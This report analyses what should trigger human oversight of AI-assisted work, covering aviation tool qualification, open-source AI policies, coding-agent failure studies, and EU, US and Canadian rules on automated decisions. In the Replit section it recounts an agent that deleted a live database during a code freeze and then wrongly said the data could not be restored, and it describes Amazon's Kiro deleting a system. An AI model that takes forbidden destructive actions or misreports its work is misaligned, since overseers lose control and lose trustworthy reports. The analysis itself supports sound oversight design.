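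| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool automates a check, and the company uses the result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could only fail to find an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

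A program that turns an engineer's diagram into flight-control code meets the first criterion. A program that searches code for calculations that might divide by zero meets the third if it only replaces an engineer's search for the same fault. It meets the second if the company also cancels some tests because the program found nothing, since those tests can no longer catch an error that the program misses.

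The severity of a possible software failure matters most for tools that write code. The same code generator needs TQL-1 evidence for software that could bring down an aircraft and TQL-4 evidence for software whose failure would be a minor nuisance. A tool that only looks for errors stays at TQL-5 whatever the severity. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C's aim of "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the work the tool replaces.

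These criteria don't depend on how important a task sounds. In *Concord*, Claude only formatted a citation, but its output went into the court document, so it would have met the first criterion. A law firm's citation checker would meet the third if it only replaced looking up each case. It would meet the second if the firm also stopped reading the cases because the checker reported no problems. AdaCore, another toolmaker, says that DO-330 isn't tied to any one industry, and that each field can define its own criteria and match them to the five levels. A hospital or a court could use the structure without the aviation details.

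Language models are hard to qualify, however. Qualifying a tool means stating in advance what it should do and then testing that it does so. The older standard, DO-178B, allowed this only for tools that always gave the same output for the same input. A coding agent accepts almost any request, and its behavior can change with every new model. For now, a company that wants AI-written code in an aircraft would find it easier to verify the code than to qualify the agent, so the code's safety would depend on what share of errors the tests and reviewers catch.

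### The Linux kernel's two kinds of duty

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, which *maintainers* review before adding. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has separate rules on responsibility and disclosure.

*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, requires whoever submits a change to review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for the change. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code. An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it must never send anything itself.

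Disclosure depends partly on the stage at which contributors used a tool. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies when a tool created a meaningful amount of the contribution, even if a person cleaned it up afterward. It exempts spelling fixes, word completion, reformatting and purely mechanical changes such as renaming variables. Contributors should also disclose if a tool found the problem that their change fixes, which is an earlier stage than most court rules cover. Dave Hansen (2025), a kernel developer, wrote during the drafting that what matters is how someone uses a tool, not which tool it is.

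The exemption for renaming is safe when an ordinary program does the renaming, because such a program changes nothing else. A chatbot asked to rename a variable might also rewrite the line, as the editing tool in *Noland* apparently rewrote quotations. So the word "mechanical" must describe what the tool did, which the contributor can check by reading the changed lines.

Until recently, the kernel had a third rule. An earlier version of *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model. In July 2026, Jeff Layton proposed removing the rule because not everyone followed it, the tag advertised AI companies, and it wasn't clear what the information was for. Another developer pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list that maintainers couldn't enforce the rule, since a contributor could deny using AI and nobody could definitely prove otherwise.

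The tag's record supports Layton. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. If AI had helped with 40% of the changes, it would have been involved in a third of the untagged ones, and a maintainer who relaxed when a change had no tag would often have been wrong to do so. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported in October that the maintainers had decided to drop the tag, and the current documentation no longer contains it.

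Some developers had wanted a more informative tag instead. In the discussion of a patch by Corbet and Brauner (2026) that would have shortened the tag, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the stages at which AI helped, such as "design, codegen, tests". Laurent Pinchart, whom Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes in a related thread, thought most participants agreed that how people had used AI was the most important information. Knowing this would be more useful to a reviewer than knowing the model's name, although a more detailed tag would not have made contributors any more honest. A reviewer who learns that AI wrote both the code and the tests, for example, knows to write a test of their own.

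Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes the news site LWN, reports that they would prefer this information in the cover letter (the note that accompanies a set of patches) rather than in the permanent changelog. The post's main complaint is that this helps the person reviewing the patch now but is much less helpful to someone trying to find out in two years whether AI-written code caused more failures.

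Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects barring AI from particular tasks. Linuxiac reports his view that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. He was answering Pinchart, who had argued that a project still needs clear expectations, even if some contributors ignore them. Torvalds's position is stronger on accuracy, because a person who understands the whole change can defend it at any stage. But a maintainer has to ask questions to find out whether a contributor has that understanding.

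### LLVM, Gentoo and Debian

LLVM is a widely used set of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a computer. Its *AI Tool Use Policy* puts most of the work on contributors, who may use any tool but must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. The rule covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. Contributors should also label changes with substantial AI content, to help reviewers and not to track which parts of LLVM came from AI.

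LLVM adopted this policy after what its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* describes as a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025. A person can now generate in minutes a large change that takes a volunteer hours to review. Under the policy, a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it, so a correct but sprawling change could fail.

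Two of LLVM's bans do depend on the task. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and nobody may use AI to fix the easy problems that LLVM reserves for newcomers. Those problems exist to teach people, so even a perfect AI fix would defeat their purpose, much as an AI-written statement would defeat the purpose of witness evidence even if it were accurate.

Gentoo, a version of Linux that users build from source code, bans AI help altogether. According to Michał Górny, its council voted unanimously on April 14, 2024, to forbid contributions created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, citing copyright, ethical and quality concerns. His original proposal listed code, documentation, messages and bug reports. A complete ban avoids arguments about which stage AI touched, but Górny acknowledged in the proposal that it couldn't cover software Gentoo takes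 from other projects. That software includes the Linux kernel, so Gentoo's users still run AI-assisted code.

Debian, another version of Linux, voted in August against banning LLMs. Contributors remain answerable for quality and licensing, and are encouraged but not required to disclose AI use (Pogorelec, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, 2026). Debian also bars people from giving confidential material, such as unpublished security bugs, to outside AI services without permission. This rule applies however early in the work someone pastes the material in, because the harm comes from what goes into the tool. Libreboot, which makes startup software for computers, replaced its total ban in November with a policy of reducing AI code, with exceptions where necessary (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026).

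### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes one that kept millions of customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

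Amazon disputed this explanation, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code (Fortune, 2026). In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also reported the Financial Times' finding that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was prepared for.

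If Amazon's account is right, the error arose during research and a human carried it into the change. The sign-off rule might not apply, because the engineer could reasonably say that AI hadn't assisted with the change itself. If it did apply, the senior engineer would see a sensible-looking change from a colleague and might never hear about the wiki. Colleagues at the second law firm in *Lacey* were in the same position when they received an outline without its history. Someone had to check the agent's advice against the current system before acting on it, and the junior engineer was better placed to do that than a later approver.

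The rule could still catch errors in code that AI did write, especially if junior engineers are worse at spotting them. But senior engineers have limited time, and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. As with the lawyer's forty summaries, how often reviewers approve the work will show little about what share of the errors they catch.

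| Rule | What triggers the duty | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | A tool automates required work and nobody verifies its output | The tool's role and the severity of failure |
| Linux kernel, sign-off | Submitting a change | The person |
| Linux kernel, disclosure | A tool wrote a meaningful part or found the problem | The stage, with small edits exempt |
| LLVM, review | Asking others to review AI-generated work | The person |
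| Gentoo | Any AI assistance | AI use at any stage |
| Debian | Submitting a change | The person |
| Amazon, as reported | An AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer | AI use and the person's rank |

### Where coding agents go wrong

To fix a bug, a coding agent has to understand the request, locate the fault, edit the code and test the result. Most research on where agents fail uses SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The agent sees the problem report, and researchers check its fix with tests it hasn't seen.

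In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), Majgaonkar and colleagues examined the logs of three coding agents and found that even in failed attempts, the agents had identified the correct files 72–81% of the time. Finding the file is only part of locating a fault, since a file may contain thousands of lines, but this suggests that most failures arise later or from a misunderstanding of the cause. Simiao Liu and colleagues read through 150 failures by hand for *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) and reached a similar conclusion. Agents mostly failed because they reasoned badly or kept repeating an approach that didn't work.

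Stronger models also seem to fail differently from weaker ones. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder set of tasks, attributed 36% of Claude Opus 4.1's failures to wrong solutions and 24% to syntax errors, while smaller models had more trouble with tools and formatting. A compiler catches syntax errors, but a well-formed solution to the wrong problem can get past the compiler, the tests and a hurried reviewer.

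Outside benchmarks, an agent can also do work that nobody wanted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani and colleagues, 2026) examines about 33,000 changes that five agents proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub, including a close reading of 600. Maintainers rejected some because they duplicated other work or added an unwanted feature, and never responded to others. They accepted documentation changes most often, and bug fixes and performance improvements least often. Testing the code would not have exposed an unwanted feature, because the code may have worked exactly as intended.

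Benchmarks also count some correct work as failures. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed in a widely used version of SWE-bench, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. All the agents in these studies ran on models that newer ones have overtaken, so the percentages are out of date, but the stages still suggest which check to use.

| Stage | Typical error | A check that could find it |
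|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | The agent builds something the requester didn't want | Ask the requester to confirm the plan |
| Locating the fault | The agent finds the right file but the wrong cause | Reproduce the bug before and after the fix |
| Editing | The fix works but breaks something else | Run all the project's tests and read the changed lines |
| Testing | The tests confirm the agent's own misreading | Have someone else write tests from the request |

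The kernel documentation already requires an assistant that reports a serious bug to try to build a reproducer, a short program that triggers the bug, and to stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Maintainers had been losing time to reports of bugs that didn't exist.

### Defects in AI-assisted changes

A change can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), by You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, examined three agents' fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Of these, 7.8% failed other tests that the project's developers had written. 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix, and when the researchers inspected a sample of those, 28.6% were certainly wrong.

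Maintainers set a higher standard than automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human work. Some objections concerned code quality rather than errors, so half overstates the defect rate, but it is a reasonable estimate of how much work a project would take on if it accepted everything that passed.

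Comparisons of AI-written and human code give mixed results. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 AI-assisted changes with 150 human ones. Its software found an average of 10.8 problems per AI-assisted change and 6.5 per human one. CodeRabbit had to infer which changes involved AI, and it has an interest in finding problems. Pogorelec describes a study by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code collections, 50 of which involved AI tools. The study found that AI-written code was no worse than human code line for line, but there was far more of it.

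Both findings could be true. Suppose human and AI code each contain two problems per 100 lines. A 150-line human change has three problems and a 300-line AI change has six, so AI looks twice as bad when problems are counted per change. But the reviewer of the longer change does have twice as many problems to find, usually in about the same time. Limiting the size of changes may therefore help more than labeling them as AI-written, and it doesn't require proof of who wrote what. LLVM tells contributors that one of the best ways to make a rejected change acceptable is to shrink it.

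### Tests that repeat the misunderstanding

Software teams often rely on tests to make up for rushed review, but that works less well if the same model writes both the code and the tests. Suppose a manager asks for a feature that cancels subscriptions "after 30 days without payment". The company means 30 days after the due date, but the model counts from the invoice date. A customer invoiced on March 1, with payment due on March 15, loses the service on March 31 instead of April 14.

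The model then writes a test that expects cancellation on March 31, and the code passes. A reviewer who reads both finds that they agree and that the arithmetic is right. The reviewer can't see the misreading in either file alone and would find it only by comparing them with what the manager wanted.

A hypothetical batch of 100 errors shows how much difference this can make. Seventy are slips, such as a misplaced minus sign, and 30 are misreadings of the request. The model's tests catch 80% of the slips but none of the misreadings, which leaves 44 errors. A reviewer who treats the tests as a guide to what the code should do catches half of the remaining slips but no misreadings. That leaves 37 errors, 30 of them misreadings. If the reviewer reads the request first and also catches half of the misreadings, 22 errors remain.

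Experiments support part of this. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 11 language models either correct or faulty code and asked them to write tests for it. On code from real projects, tests written for faulty code were 47% worse at detecting bugs. The models evidently inferred the correct behavior partly from the code they were given. This has the same effect on the tests as a model repeating its own misreading, though the two are not quite the same.

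Using a different model is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Posch reports that the kernel project now runs several leading models on each patch to filter out one model's false claims. This should work well against random inventions, but it will help less when every model interprets an ambiguous request the same way.

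The kernel's instructions for AI assistants involve the same trade-off. They recommend writing a fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning available, and say that this leads to more accurate fixes. But the model could also carry a wrong diagnosis into the fix. A reproducer limits that risk because running it shows whether the bug occurs. The instructions also let the assistant verify a fix by repeating its analysis, which is a much weaker check if the analysis was wrong.

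Tests are more independent when the test writer, human or AI, sees the original request but not the code. For important features, the person who made the request should supply a few examples with the expected answers. In the subscription case, one line with three dates would have been enough.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

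The agent's later explanation was that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database. If the results did look empty, the first error was in analysis, and the harm came when the agent acted on it. But the explanation is weak evidence, because the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. A log of its commands would be more reliable.

A duty to review code would probably not have applied, because reviewers look at proposed changes to source code before a project adopts them, and this command went straight to the database. Even if a rule had required someone to review all the agent's work, a reviewer the next morning would only have found that the data was gone. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing didn't stop the agent either, because it could still run the command without his consent.

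Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced changes that didn't depend on anyone reading code. Replit would automatically separate the database developers experiment with from the one customers use, make data easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. These measures limit the damage an error can cause, whichever stage it comes from. A duty to approve commands could add protection if it applied to irreversible ones and the approver could see exactly what each would delete.

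Amazon had a similar incident in December 2025. Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, which summarizes the press reports, describes how engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes and it deleted and recreated the system it was working on. This interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. PC Gamer notes that Amazon called the outages that month "extremely limited" and preferred to describe such problems as a matter of access. Access was part of the problem, which supports treating permission to act as a separate trigger for oversight. An engineer could have approved every line Kiro wrote without knowing it could delete the whole system.

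### How much people still steer

An oversight duty triggered by AI drafting would cover most of the code at some companies. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That figure measures whether a person was involved in a change, not whether anyone checked it. A person who types one sentence of instruction has steered the change but may never read the result. The remaining 12% may still have had a reviewer, since someone can approve a change without contributing to it.

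When AI writes most of the code, knowing that it wrote a particular change does little to help a reviewer choose what to read first. Aviation's second factor, the severity of failure, is more useful. If a company made 1,000 changes a week and people steered 88% of them, the other 120 would go through without human steering. The company could start by sorting those 120 by what they can break, and have someone read the ones that affect payments or customer data before those that change a button's color.

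## General AI laws that exempt preparatory work

Rules for a single profession can name the stages of its work, such as drafting a brief or writing a clinical note. General AI laws cover many areas, such as hiring, lending and public benefits, so legislators tend to base duties on how much an AI system contributes to a decision about a person. Systems that only prepare the decision face lighter duties or none.

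A hypothetical hiring case shows how exempting preparatory work can go wrong. A thousand people apply for an engineering job. A parser, which is software that turns CVs into database profiles, doesn't recognize one applicant's Nigerian university and leaves out her degree. A second program ranks the applicants by how well their profiles match the job and places her 640th. The recruiter shortlists the top 100, reads their profiles, and rejects everyone else. The recruiter therefore rejects her because of an error the parser made before any person or program had assessed her.

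### The four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Companies that develop systems for these uses, called providers, must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system qualifies for the exemption if its provider intends it to do any one of four things.

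| Condition | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labeling an applicant's documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improve the result of completed human work | Polishing a promotion report after the manager has set the rating | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing past benefits checks for consistency | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
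| Perform a task that prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

The promotion report comes from the European Commission's *Employment* page, and the other examples come from its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants almost certainly does this. The draft guidelines also give the less obvious example of a tool that looks for departures from a firm's usual hiring decisions. It could qualify under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

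Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Before selling a system, they must write down their reasons and register it in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration but kept both duties. Authorities can demand the written assessment, order changes, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. These duties leave a record of why the provider considered the system harmless, but they don't require anyone to measure errors such as how often a parser omits a degree.

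The same amendments postponed the rules for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act required guidelines on Article 6 by February 2, 2026, but the European Commission didn't publish a draft until May 19. It took comments until June 23, according to CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidelines as a draft in August. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

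### How the Commission reads the exemptions

The European Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider whose system meets one of them doesn't have to prove separately that the system is low-risk. But the system's potential to materially influence the outcome affects whether it meets a condition.

Three of the four conditions depend on the stage of work. A preparatory task must come before the assessment begins, and the second and third conditions apply only after a person has completed the work or the assessment. The other condition, for narrow procedural tasks, can cover work done during the assessment. A preparatory tool's output must also be general. Software can show a benefits official the relevant law and internal guidelines, but it loses the exemption if it evaluates the claimant's case.

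Two tools used at the same stage can face different rules. The Commission would exempt a tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required qualifications into a job description. A tool that chooses the required qualifications is high-risk because that choice affects who can get the job. This distinction is better than one based on drafting alone, which would treat both tools the same way.

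Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a high-risk system exempt. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include ranking tools whose results recruiters can override and a background-check tool whose risk labels may exclude people before anyone reads their files. A provider can cite human involvement only as evidence that the tool's own task is limited.

The Commission is less convincing on preparatory tasks. It treats a task's role and its proximity to the final human decision as decisive. The experiments on automation give some support for using proximity, but it is a poor guide to how much an error will affect later steps. The parser is the tool furthest from the recruiter's decision, yet its mistake determined the ranking.

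On its own, a CV parser would probably be exempt. The European Commission exempts a tool that organizes information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. Its website calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The draft guidelines say that sorting degrees into standard categories may be preparatory if the tool gives them no evaluative weight. A parser that leaves out a foreign degree isn't evaluating the applicant either, but the omission can harm the applicant as much as a low score.

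The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission would judge this from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, much as the British regulator does for AI scribes. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help the provider if its marketing promotes a high-risk use. But no provider intends its parser to lose degrees, so a high error rate wouldn't by itself change the classification.

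Another exempt tool on the European Commission's list checks professional licenses against official registers. It reports either "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff follow up any problem by hand. If a foreign license came back unconfirmed, someone would look into it. The parser lacks this safeguard, but a parser could report "university not recognized" instead of leaving the degree out.

### Systems that work together

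A provider might try to avoid the high-risk label by splitting its product into modules that each look harmless. The European Commission's draft prevents this by treating several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A module loses any exemption it would have had alone. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps, so a hiring agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and drafts rejections is high-risk as a whole, even if reading CVs would be exempt by itself.

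A procedural tool connected to a high-risk system can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence an individual case. The parser feeds the ranking directly, so it would probably count as part of a high-risk system if one company sold the two programs as a package. The draft therefore covers the effect of a tool's output on later stages, which rules limited to AI drafting do not cover.

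The answer is less clear if the employer buys the programs from different companies. The parser's provider may have intended it only for a searchable database, without knowing that a ranking program would use the results. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that connected the parser to the ranking program might have done that, perhaps without realizing it.

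The employer would still have duties as a user of the ranking program. Article 26 requires users to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A regulator could apply this to the parsed profiles, and an employer checking them might discover that the parser often fails on Nigerian degrees. But data can be representative of the applicants as a group and wrong about one of them.

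### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

EU data protection law already treats some preparatory work as a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent, with safeguards such as the right to human intervention. A company that only supplied scores to others could argue that it made no decisions.

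SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument after a lender refused someone a loan. The applicant had asked how SCHUFA calculated the score, and the agency described its method only in general terms. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

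The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted as mere preparation, only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it usually wouldn't know how the agency had produced the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the agency, which does know.

On the same reasoning, the ranking in the hiring case probably counts as a decision. The recruiter read the top 100 profiles carefully but rejected the other 900 people purely because of their rank. An employer should therefore measure its reliance on the ranking among the people it rejected. If the recruiter also turned down 80 of the 100 shortlisted applicants, the employer could truthfully say that its staff often departed from the ranking, even though nobody had reviewed the other 900 rejections.

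The parser's output is probably not a decision, because copying a degree into a database doesn't predict or evaluate anything. But the GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, whichever stage of the work it comes from. The applicant can ask for a copy of her profile and have the degree restored, but she would first have to suspect that it was missing, and she is unlikely to learn that from a standard rejection email.

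### Where California, Colorado and Canada draw the line

California's privacy agency regulates automated decision-making technology only when it replaces a person in making decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. A covered business must notify people in advance, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use the technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

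The rules don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by supplying a score used as a key factor, but the agency dropped that part in 2025.

A recruiter who rejects 900 people by rank fails this test, so the rules would cover the ranking program. If the recruiter read every profile before rejecting anyone, the rules would probably no longer apply. But the degree that the ranking program missed is also missing from the engineer's profile, so reading the profile wouldn't reveal the error. The employer could avoid the duties by doing a review that couldn't help her.

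California also has employment discrimination regulations, which have covered automated systems since October 2025. They apply to software that facilitates a human hiring decision, so they cover résumé screening. If the software lost foreign degrees and this put people of some national origins at a disadvantage, the employer could be liable. The regulations also require employers to keep their records for four years, which would help someone trace the error afterwards, but they don't require a check of each profile.

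In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to technology used to "materially influence" an important decision about a person, including a job applicant. The new law drops the old one's impact assessments, risk-management programs and duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law also covers some data that California's rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

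Colorado's law has a broad basic definition that includes output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, but its duties apply only when the technology materially influences the result, as Mondaq reports. The definition has exceptions for databases, spreadsheets and spell-checking, among other tools, according to PPC Land (2026). The parser fills a database but also interprets what applicants wrote, so a regulator could reasonably place it inside or outside those exceptions.

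In August 2026, the state's attorney general proposed detailed standards for material influence and requirements for meaningful human review. Byte Back (2026) advised businesses to send comments before a hearing on October 26. For the hiring case, the standards would need to cover omissions, because a missing degree can influence a ranking as much as a low score does, even though the recruiter sees no output to rely on.

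Colorado gives people rights after a decision goes against them. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, they can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. These rights suit the engineer's case well because she knows she has a degree that the recruiter doesn't know about. But to use them she needs to see what her profile contained, and only the attorney general can enforce them if the employer ignores them.

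Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest scope of the three. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a ranking program counts even if an official makes every decision. A federal department must complete an impact assessment before it uses a system. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels based on the possible harm. The department has more duties at higher levels, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

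Canada's approach avoids arguments about whether a tool influenced a decision enough to count, but it requires departments to assess many tools that turn out to be low-risk. The directive doesn't bind private employers, so it would apply to the engineer only if she had sought a job in a federal department.

### The missing degree under each law

| Law | Parser | Ranking program | Effect of the recruiter's involvement |
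|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt alone, but covered in a package with the ranking program | High-risk | Doesn't change the classification |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not a decision | Probably a decision | Genuine review of each rejection could take it outside the article |
| California's privacy rules | Probably not covered by itself | Covered if the recruiter rejects by rank | Sufficient review takes it outside the rules |
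| Colorado's law | Unclear | Probably covered | The applicant may be able to have a human reconsider |
| Canada's directive, for federal jobs | Arguably covered, as part of a system that assists the decision | Covered | Required for the final decision at the higher levels |

All five would probably cover the ranking program in this case, but none clearly requires anyone to compare the engineer's profile with her CV. The AI Act comes closest if the two programs count as one system, because its accuracy requirements would then also apply to the parser.

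Checking the shortlist wouldn't help. Suppose the parser drops a qualification from 30 of the 1,000 CVs, and all 30 applicants rank below 100th and miss the shortlist. A recruiter who compares every shortlisted profile with the original CV will find none of these errors. Making the same comparison for a random 50 of the 900 rejected applicants would find one or two on average.

Having the parser mark universities it doesn't recognize would be much more effective. If it marked 40 profiles, including all 30 with a lost qualification, the recruiter could find those 30 by opening 40 CVs. This wouldn't work if the parser skipped the line without detecting a university in it, so the employer should test it on CVs with known foreign degrees before relying on the marks.

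### Facts that were never in the file

The recruiter could find the engineer's degree because it is still in her CV, but in a benefits claim the missing fact may not be in any document the agency holds. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the money they issue.

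The checks take place after a caseworker makes a preliminary decision but before the household receives anything. The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model picked out the cases most likely to contain an error, and staff searched those cases. In the second, AI read each file and flagged specific discrepancies for staff to resolve. The third combined the two.

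Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI could detect a wage copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant had never mentioned. The AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect, and staff corrected 80% of the genuine errors they reviewed. When staff searched part of a case without a flag, they had a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in that part.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
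|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Statistical model alone | 25 |
| Both | 26 |
| AI flags alone, if AI could also detect unreported facts | 27 |

The statistical model alone typically took about seven times as much staff time to reach the target as the two methods together. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after AI flags alone had caught every error they could detect. In California, they brought the rate below 6% quickly. Two agencies could therefore buy the same tool and get very different results, depending on how many of their errors left evidence in the file.

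Chohlas-Wood built the simulation on the assumption that AI misses unreported facts, so it doesn't prove that AI does. It also doesn't show that every check before a decision misses them, because staff in the simulation had a 50% chance of correcting an unreported job, the same as for a typing mistake. That chance seems generous for a search meant to take ten minutes. State auditors found the errors in the data through much more intensive reviews, in which they interviewed households again and gathered new information.

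Suppose 100 cases each contain one error, of which 70 are visible in the file and 30 come from facts nobody reported. At the study's rates, AI flags and staff review would correct about 45 of the visible errors. Perfect flags and reviewers would correct all 70 but miss the other 30. A reviewer can find those only by contacting the household or consulting another source, such as an employer's wage records.

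The combined method also has a weakness here, because staff checked only the flags once the AI had flagged something in a case. If a file contained a mistyped rent and the household also had an unreported job, staff might correct the rent, miss the job and approve the wrong benefit. An agency that adopts this method could have staff ask about new jobs and other income changes whenever they contact a household about a flag.

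## Choosing what triggers a duty and writing the rule

The rules for lawyers, doctors, scientists, programmers and public bodies use six kinds of trigger. A duty can depend on the stage at which someone used AI, the type of output, the severity and reversibility of the harm, how easily a person can check the work, or how much the AI influenced a decision. It can also apply to a named person whether or not anyone used AI. Most workplaces need a combination, because a trigger that identifies the right work may not specify what to check.

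### Six triggers compared

A stage trigger works best when an office has measured its errors and found that most enter at one stage. People then know before they start whether they will have to do a check, and they can do it while the sources are still open. A firm can build the trigger into its software, for instance by switching off the writing assistant in its template for witness statements. The trigger fails when nobody knows which stages involved AI.

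If a duty covers a type of output, such as every citation, drug dose or payment figure, nobody needs to know which stage the AI touched. These checks also catch people's own mistakes. They are weak at catching omissions, but a list of required contents, such as allergies in a clinical note, helps catch the ones the rule-writer can foresee.

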